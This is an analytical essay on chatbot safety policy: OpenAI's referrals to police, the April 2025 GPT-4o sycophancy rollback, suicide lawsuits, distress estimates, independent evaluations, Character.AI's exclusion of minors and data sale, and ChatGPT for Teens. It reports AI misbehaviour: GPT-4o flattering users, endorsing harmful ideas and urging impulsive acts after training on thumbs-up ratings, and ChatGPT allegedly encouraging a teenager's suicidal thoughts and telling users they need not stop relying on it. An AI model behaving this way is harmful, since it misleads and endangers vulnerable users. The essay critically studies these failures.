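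OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". As Rijo notes, OpenAI has not committed to publishing particular figures, so it could leave out the number of bans or its classifiers' errors. A useful report would at least include how many flagged users staff reviewed, how many they referred to the police, and how often the police found a real threat.

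OpenAI reports child sexual abuse far more often than violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, between January and June 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or roughly 300 times the number of referrals for violence.

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, but OpenAI decides for itself when to refer violent conversations to the police. Possessing an abuse image is usually a crime in itself, and hash-matching can recognise known images. Most violent conversations are legal, and staff have to predict what the user will do next. Because of these differences, the contrast does not mean that OpenAI takes violence 300 times less seriously.

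In the same half-year, governments sent OpenAI 620 requests for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. The police usually make such requests about somebody they already suspect. A referral from OpenAI may give them a new name, or new evidence about somebody they already know of.

### The arguments over wider referral

Supporters of referring more cases to the police can cite officers' earlier visits to the shooter's home. NPR reports in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) that Canadian police had gone there several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. The plaintiffs argue that if OpenAI had referred the conversations it held, officers might have connected them with this history and intervened.

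This is a good reason to refer some uncertain cases, because the police can often rule a person out or recognise a danger using facts that no AI company has. But it doesn't prove that a referral would have prevented this attack. The police had known enough to remove guns, and the attack still happened. A referral in June 2025 would also have reached them eight months before the attack, when they might have found nothing that justified further action.

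Some critics want the law to set the threshold. Marple favours compulsory reporting because the people who now oversee a company's safety systems also profit from its products. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what companies should do once they detect alarming behaviour. Eby has called for national rules on when AI companies should contact the police.

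Geist accepts that a report would have been better in hindsight, but opposes a lower threshold. A legal duty to report suspicious remarks would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and the same reasoning would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. If the standard is too low, people could face police investigations over things they wrote in private. Geist would first make companies publish their criteria and how many reports they make to the police each year. If the criteria then proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

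A dangerous user could read detailed published criteria and avoid the listed signs, a problem Geist's proposal does not resolve. Publishing totals and error rates carries little of that risk, and would also show whether a company's referrals resemble the strict or the loose end of the table above.

Referring more users to the police could also discourage people who would benefit from talking. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before a doctor, but may say nothing if they expect to be reported. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to those who need them. He also doubts that courts should treat a chatbot's words as a defective product, because he considers them a matter of free speech.

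According to OpenAI's defence, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), the shooter disliked ChatGPT's more cautious answers in late 2025 and spoke of switching to another AI tool. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. One person's behaviour is thin evidence, but it suggests that strict monitoring at one company can move a dangerous user to a service that nobody monitors.

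Companies have options other than doing nothing or calling the police. OpenAI already notifies some parents when a teenager appears to be in acute distress, and in April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. A relative could judge an ambiguous message better than a stranger. But alerting a relative would be dangerous when the relative may be a target, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the shooter's first victims were her own family.

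### Whether looking creates a duty

OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also relies on ChatGPT users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas. The company has taken a similar position over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

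The comparison with a therapist helps OpenAI in some ways. A therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and seldom meets any of them. If the shooter's messages identified neither the school nor any plaintiff, there was also no particular person to warn. But the plaintiffs complain that OpenAI did not tell the police, who can act without knowing the intended victim. OpenAI's newer criteria allow a referral even when the user has named no target.

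정 adds that falling below a company's internal threshold does not settle what the law required. OpenAI set the threshold itself, and a court may have to decide whether the company was careful enough in doing so.

Such a ruling could discourage monitoring. Once a company uses classifiers and staff to search for dangerous conversations, a court may conclude that it has taken control of the risk. 정 worries that the company would then carry more liability than one that had not looked. Other companies might respond by reviewing fewer conversations, or by storing less data so that there is nothing to review.

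Reporting everything would not protect a company from legal risk either. 정 explains that under South Korean law, a company that voluntarily gives investigators a user's conversation may have to show that someone's life or safety was in urgent danger. It could therefore face a privacy claim if it reports a conversation and a negligence claim if it doesn't.

Lawmakers could require every large chatbot company to monitor for threats to life, which would reduce the advantage of not monitoring. They could also protect a company that follows published criteria in good faith, even if its decision turns out to be wrong. That would fit Geist's view that OpenAI should be judged on how good its process was and whether it followed that process.

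Any such test needs a reliable record of the process. 정 recommends that companies establish in advance how to assess how specific and imminent a threat is and who makes the decision, and that they record the reasons in a form nobody can later alter. The plaintiffs are seeking OpenAI's records of its internal deliberations, which could show whether its investigators recommended a referral in June 2025 and, if so, who turned them down.

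## GPT-4o: withdrawing an update and changing how ChatGPT answers people in distress

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits concern a ChatGPT user who was a danger to others. Many more users are at risk of harming themselves or are losing touch with reality, and a chatbot's answers can make their condition worse. Because of such risks, OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in October it changed how ChatGPT answers people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or an unhealthy attachment to it.

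Both revisions involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and then updated several times. By April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How training came to reward flattery

OpenAI published two accounts of the April update. In the first, a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin", but welcomed the longer second account and compared it to the reports engineers write after a system failure.

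That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. Staff first train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

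The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up records how a user feels when reading an answer, before they know whether the advice was good.

Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to sell candles online. A candid answer explains the risks, while a flattering one calls the plan brave. In this invented example, the main reward signal gives the candid answer 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 5, but a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9.

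| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery even though nobody has told the model to flatter. OpenAI believes that something like this happened, and that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

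OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past chats, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish the real weights or establish how much each change contributed.

### What the tests missed

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results with those of the old one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though staff also checked answers on suicide and health.

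None of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But the research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the error because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will look better on a test that measures approval.

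The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good test results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

### Withdrawal within days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says it endorsed harmful ideas.

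Over the next two days, staff monitored early use and user feedback, which included many complaints. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI was able to respond quickly because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own servers. But it detected the problem through monitoring only after it had released the update. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had little warning that ChatGPT might behave differently.

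OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a launch even if staff cannot measure them precisely and the A/B test looks good. The company also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, offer an optional early trial of some updates, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

These rules address the mistake OpenAI made, but they still leave the decision to launch with the company, which released the April update despite its testers' doubts. Restoring the old version removed only the latest increase in sycophancy, so the model was still sycophantic to some degree.

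OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to make such use a larger part of its safety work.

### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents.

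Their claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was careful. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of improvements it hoped to make to its safeguards, including easier access to emergency services.

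OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility. According to PolitiFact, the company said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

Whatever that argument's legal force, a written ban on self-harm protects someone in a crisis only if the developer notices the danger and responds well.

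Seven more parties sued in November 2025 over suicides and other mental health emergencies. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases, including the Raines', proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the court was still approving the lawyers who would lead the litigation for the plaintiffs. Eight US states filed their own suits in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

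### Estimating how many users are in distress

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI estimated how common such conversations were. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

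These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate for suicidal planning therefore represents

0.15% × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week

The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people would have been unwell without it.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for those signs in real conversations. It warned that the results could change substantially as its methods improved. One reason is that false positives can outnumber true cases when a condition is rare. The same problem arises in detecting users who are planning violence.

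Some invented error rates show how much this matters. Suppose a detector flags 0.15% of 800 million users. If it catches a share c of the people who are really planning suicide and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then

true share = (0.15% − f) ÷ (c − f)

| True cases caught (c) | Other users wrongly flagged (f) | People really planning suicide |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 1.4 million |
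| 80% | 0.05% | 1.0 million |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.5 million |
| 40% | 0.01% | 2.8 million |

The estimate is half a million people if the detector wrongly flags one user in 1,000 and 1.4 million if it wrongly flags one in 10,000, though both error rates sound low. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so its figure is best read as "probably somewhere around a million" and not as a count.

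The hospital-records study *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* presents its estimate, 0.013%, as consistent with OpenAI's figures for psychosis. This is weak support for those figures because the study counted psychosis patients whose records mentioned that a chatbot had made their symptoms worse, while OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms from any cause. The study also found many cases after GPT-4o's release, but its design could not show that the model was responsible.

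### The October changes and their reported results

OpenAI released its main update on 3 October 2025. By then ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5, launched in August. OpenAI trained it to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional help. For example, if a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model should acknowledge their fear but tell them plainly that this is impossible. If a user prefers ChatGPT to people, the model should encourage them to spend time with people.

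OpenAI also made some changes outside the model. It expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed over several months. They wrote ideal answers, analysed the model's replies, rated their safety and advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so OpenAI could not get an exact training standard from their judgments.

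OpenAI reported improvements on every measure.

| Area | Fall in poor answers in real use | Fall in poor answers, judged by clinicians | Score on OpenAI's automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. Even so, the clinicians found much smaller improvements than the automated tests did. On psychosis, the automated test implies that poor answers fell by 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%), against 39% in the clinicians' comparison.

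Part of the gain on the automated tests may come from how OpenAI chose the questions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that staff built the tests around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal answers. Models vary their answers, so a model that failed a question once may pass it the next time without having improved.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The researchers selected real conversations in which chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, had behaved badly, and gave them to GPT-4o again. The share of replies with delusional content fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. The researchers had expected a fall because they had picked bad conversations, though differences in settings or memory may explain some of it.

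### Who should grade the repairs

OpenAI defined the problem, built the detector, changed the model and graded the result. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI's definitions were unclear and that it had neither described its method in detail nor committed to publishing regular updates. It also questioned how independent the clinicians were and whether they could change what the company did. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, has also questioned the company's commitment to transparency.

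Tech Policy Press criticised OpenAI's funding for research on AI and mental health. The company offered grants of $5,000 to $100,000, while the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 was $642,918. The publication's more serious complaint was that OpenAI withheld its records of how people use ChatGPT, which researchers need more than money.

OpenAI's published answer is that outside clinicians reviewed its definitions and saw improvements themselves, that its tests are deliberately hard, and that its estimates are provisional. This is a fair defence against the charge that it invented good results, but it does not allow anyone else to repeat the measurements. OpenAI also warned that its future figures might not be comparable with these.

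OpenAI could let outside groups study distress among ChatGPT users without handing over private chats. Anthropic has let outside groups design studies of Claude's traffic and see only summaries.

### What independent tests found

Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's models without access to the company's records. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another AI model play a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or grand scientific ideas. In some of the 56 conversations, research assistants pasted its messages into the ChatGPT app and graded the replies over 20 turns. Others ran through the API.

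In the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. In a conversation about vaccines, for instance, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering. But GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per turn, more often than it disagreed. The sample was small and the graders agreed only moderately, though the main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

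Kirgis and colleagues also compared GPT-5's API results from August and early October. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October, the proportions had roughly reversed. OpenAI's update of 3 October may explain this. The model's name in the API had not changed, so a researcher relying on the August results would have had no obvious sign that they were out of date.

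Moore and colleagues tested newer models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. GPT-5.4's replies contained delusional content 15.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o and 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. This is good evidence that OpenAI's models got worse in this respect with GPT-4o and have improved since.

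Long conversations remained a weakness. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but it used its own test. The DelusionEval results are also limited because 18 people cannot represent all users and the AI model that judged the replies matched human judgements only 77.9% of the time. OpenAI partly funded the work.

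*Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of test messages about self-harm and suicide, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so for 44% and 29%. The results favour a rival product, the mental health chatbot Ash, whose rate was 0.4%, so they need independent confirmation. They are still a reason to repeat safety tests with every release instead of assuming that a fix will last.

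*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, in mental health conversations. GPT-5-mini scored higher at detecting a crisis (8.95 out of 10 against 8.03) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.79). When the user was having a panic attack, its advice score was two points lower than GPT-4o's.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that ChatGPT Health, a separate product, triggered suicide alerts inconsistently, even when users described specific plans, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026).

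### The expert council and trusted contacts

A better answer may not be enough for someone in immediate danger. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a feature that OpenAI began offering to adults in May 2026. A user nominates another adult they know as a trusted contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.

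A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message doesn't include quotes from the chat.

OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour. Common Sense Media, a group that assesses media for families, tested ChatGPT's similar alerts for parents and found that they often arrived more than 24 hours late.

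The feature leaves the choice to users, which limits whom it can help. Isolated people may have nobody to nominate, and others will not think to name someone while they are well. Users can remove their contact at any time, perhaps even after the warning. As with referrals to the police, some people may avoid confiding in ChatGPT because it could trigger an alert, although others should be reassured that alerts leave out chat details.

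OpenAI developed the feature with advice from its network of doctors, the American Psychological Association and its own Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor on the council, praised the feature in OpenAI's announcement. Her endorsement is little evidence of whether OpenAI would follow the council's advice when it was costly or unwelcome.

### Retiring GPT-4o

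OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After users protested that they needed time to adapt and preferred GPT-4o's warmth, the company restored the model for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users chose the model each day and that newer models let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. The percentage probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since most ChatGPT users did not pay and so did not have the option.

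*ChatGPT GPT-4o* (2026) quotes a Reddit post that called for a "massive global protest" on 12 and 13 February. Some users had relied on GPT-4o for emotional support and creative work, and compared losing it to the end of a relationship. According to *OpenAI is officially killing GPT-4o and users are freaking out (again)* (2026), Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said newer models had more guardrails against "bad attachments".

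The protesters' wishes deserved weight, but it was hard to tell from them what was good for the protesters, because people can prefer a model that serves them badly. OpenAI had learned this from the April update, but it still used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Warmth itself may not be the problem, since *Empathy Is Not What Changed* found almost equal empathy scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini. A company can try to train a model to disagree when it should while keeping a kind tone.

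Removing a model abruptly can also hurt the people whose attachment to it is a concern. OpenAI's two weeks' notice gave them some time to prepare, but its announcement included no specific support for those who were struggling.

The retirement did not end all use of the model, because OpenAI initially kept it in the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users attached to the model were making their own substitutes. Those who used the API may have had less protection than before. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API.

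## Character.AI and ChatGPT: limits for users under 18

Some people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement had relied on it for emotional support. Children become attached to chatbots too, and a company can respond by excluding them or giving them a more restricted product. Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. OpenAI let teenagers keep using ChatGPT but gave them a restricted version. Both limits protect only the children whom the company identifies as under 18.

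### How Character.AI came to exclude minors

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users write personalities for characters and publish them for others to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The characters acted as friends, therapists and romantic partners, and a great many users were minors. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts the best-known case, that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown linked to his romantic and sexual relationship with a character.

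His mother sued in October 2024. Around the same time, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directed users to a crisis line if they mentioned self-harm, clearer reminders that characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour's use. Two Texas families sued in December, and the state's attorney general opened an inquiry. The company then introduced a separate model for teenagers, with stricter filters on romantic and sexual content. In March 2025 it added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had spent on the service and which characters they had talked to, but not what they had discussed.

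More families sued in September 2025, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in 2023. That month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they monitored their chatbots' effects on children.

Even with the safeguards, children could still talk for as long as they wanted to a character that stayed in its role, which was the main attraction. The safeguards were also easy to avoid. Parents received the email only if the child entered the parent's address, and a child who gave a false date of birth did not get the model for teenagers.

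On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 within a month. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, and it introduced age checks. It called these steps "more conservative than our peers".

Minors could still use other parts of the service. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office, which sued in January 2026, objected that under-18s could use a feature called Stories to set up explicit and romantic scenarios between characters. Choosing a scenario probably creates less attachment than months of private conversation, but if Kentucky is right, minors could still get sexual content through Stories.

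Character.AI settled several of the families' lawsuits early in 2026. Later that year it announced closer monitoring of conversations and more help for users who mentioned suicide.

### What happened to the chats

By the autumn Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October and put its business up for sale. Its assets included its users' conversations.

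The US Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on which data the company could sell and on what terms. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not insist.

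In November Character.AI accepted an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included chats, internet addresses, location data and the risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. A judge made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors.

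The attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. objected, saying Character.AI had promised users that it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The proposed terms did not stop the buyer from reselling the chats or, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, require it to honour requests to delete them. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive information.

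In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had collected the data lawfully. Jones cites a test in which a character posing as a therapist wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) presents the deal as the sale of a working service rather than of data. Existing users will keep their accounts and chat histories, which move to the new owner. The buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or their associated data. Disney won a separate $20 million licence to some of the technology, which does not include the chats. Both deals needed the court's approval, and the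 judge scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Leaving out the minors' accounts meets the attorneys general's most urgent demand, but the exclusion depends on the ages in Character.AI's records, so the buyer would still get the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult. It seems the buyer would also get chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 15, although the attorneys general argue that state law protects conversations from childhood. Character.AI did not say in its announcement whether it would delete the data it held back.

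Character.AI calculated the risk scores for safety, but a buyer could use them to identify people who are easy to exploit. Other companies that monitor their users could create the same risk. Bloomberg Government's *Collateralizing PII* (2025) describes customer information as a core asset in the bankruptcies of consumer companies, governed by rules that lawmakers designed for other kinds of property. A company can reduce the danger by deleting chats and scores once it no longer needs them, though this also destroys evidence that a court or a bereaved family may later need.

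### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. In January 2026 it said it would automatically give users under 18 a more protected version of ChatGPT, and on 18 August it launched an expanded version called ChatGPT for Teens. This is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings rather than a separate app or model, and it applies to any account that OpenAI knows or suspects belongs to someone aged 13 to 17.

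Teenagers cannot turn off ChatGPT's filter for sensitive content. OpenAI's rules also forbid the model to use romantic language with them, take part in sexual or violent role-play, or imply that it has feelings. At the end of October, OpenAI announced that it would also limit what teenagers can learn about weapons.

Since many teenagers claim to be adults, OpenAI estimates users' ages with a machine learning model. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the model's inputs are the user's stated age, the age of the account, when and how the person uses it, and what they talk about. Each signal is weak by itself, since a question about algebra homework on a weekday afternoon may come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. The system therefore needs several signals that suggest the same age.

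OpenAI says that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Until then, the user gets some extra protections, but weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin reports that the system now also keeps checking after its first estimate and can later change which version a user gets.

An adult whom the system has mistaken for a teenager can appeal through Persona, a company that verifies ages from a selfie or an identity document. Appeals correct only this kind of error, because a 14-year-old mistaken for an adult has little reason to report it.

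The Youth AI Safety Institute found that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features, so outsiders cannot tell how often the age estimates are wrong. Some invented numbers show the choice OpenAI faces. Suppose that 10 million accounts claim to belong to adults, and that 500,000 of them really belong to minors. If the system recognises 80% of those minors and mistakes 3% of the adults for minors, then

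missed minors = 500,000 × 20% = 100,000

misclassified adults = 9,500,000 × 3% = 285,000

OpenAI could also demand more evidence before it moves an account, or less.

| Evidence required | Minors recognised | Adults misclassified | Missed minors | Misclassified adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 50% | 0.5% | 250,000 | 47,500 |
| Some | 80% | 3% | 100,000 | 285,000 |
| A little | 95% | 10% | 25,000 | 950,000 |

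Moving from the middle setting to the last one would protect 75,000 more minors and restrict 665,000 more adults, or about nine adults for each additional minor. That may be a reasonable tradeoff, because a misclassified adult loses some features and has to show a selfie, which is far less serious than a mistaken police visit. Minors are also much more common than users planning violence, so false alarms do not overwhelm the true cases as they do in police referrals.

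### What parents can see

To use the parental controls, a parent creates an account and links it to the teenager's. The parent can then change settings such as Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints instead of answers.

Parents cannot read the conversations, but they receive an alert if OpenAI's systems detect a serious risk of suicide, self-harm, violence or, since September 2026, disordered eating. The two alerts that the Institute's testers received after the launch named the subject but gave neither the teenager's words nor the time of the conversation. Leaving out the words protects the teenager's privacy, but there is no such benefit to leaving out the time, and without it a parent cannot tell whether the danger arose ten minutes ago or yesterday.

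Teenagers can refuse to link their accounts and can unlink them at any time. The Youth AI Safety Institute warned in August that parental controls do little for most families, who do not understand them or never set them up. Automatic restrictions therefore matter more.

### The Common Sense Media test

The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025. Its staff tested ChatGPT on accounts with teenagers' ages in July and August 2026. They repeated the tests after ChatGPT for Teens launched, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 prompts about mental health called for a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource.

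On 7 October the Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep them off it. The rating is based on how severe and how likely each harm is, not on an average score. ChatGPT generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused sexual role-play, but the Institute reported failures in five areas: alerts to parents, support in a crisis, friend-like talk, schoolwork and age prediction.

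To test the alerts, staff created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's, and wrote as teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. One character was a 13-year-old who asked how to cut herself more deeply. No parent's account received an alert. The testers received four alerts during weeks of other testing. Two of those came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious message.

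OpenAI replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for several hours, and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the Institute, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. The Institute did not publish how many accounts had passed the waiting period, so OpenAI's objection weakens the result. But OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after seeing a draft of the findings, so parents would not have known about it either.

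The Institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish this. The accounts that triggered them were also paid, while the new accounts were free, so the difference may have another cause.

The Institute's before-and-after figures for crisis support cover the 201 prompts that called for a resource.

| Share of ChatGPT's replies that | Before launch | After launch |
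|---|---|---|
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a particular kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall in the top row is about six replies, which could be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more overall. They fell most for depression, from 63% of replies to 3%, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol problems. OpenAI said that in its own, larger data, teenagers saw hotline information more often over the same period. Both findings could be true, because real teenagers ask a different mix of questions from the testers, but OpenAI's claim is hard to assess without the figures.

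Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and the replies were about half as long as before. They were also harder to read, and far fewer of them asked whether the teenager was safe. In one conversation, a tester claimed to have gone four days without sleep and to be hearing voices, and ChatGPT asked which of two replies the user preferred. OpenAI had learned how misleading such preferences can be from its April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter users, and a teenager in that state is especially poorly placed to judge which reply is better.

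ChatGPT also continued to talk like a friend. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," the same answer it had given before the launch. This contradicts OpenAI's stated aim of not encouraging emotional dependence.

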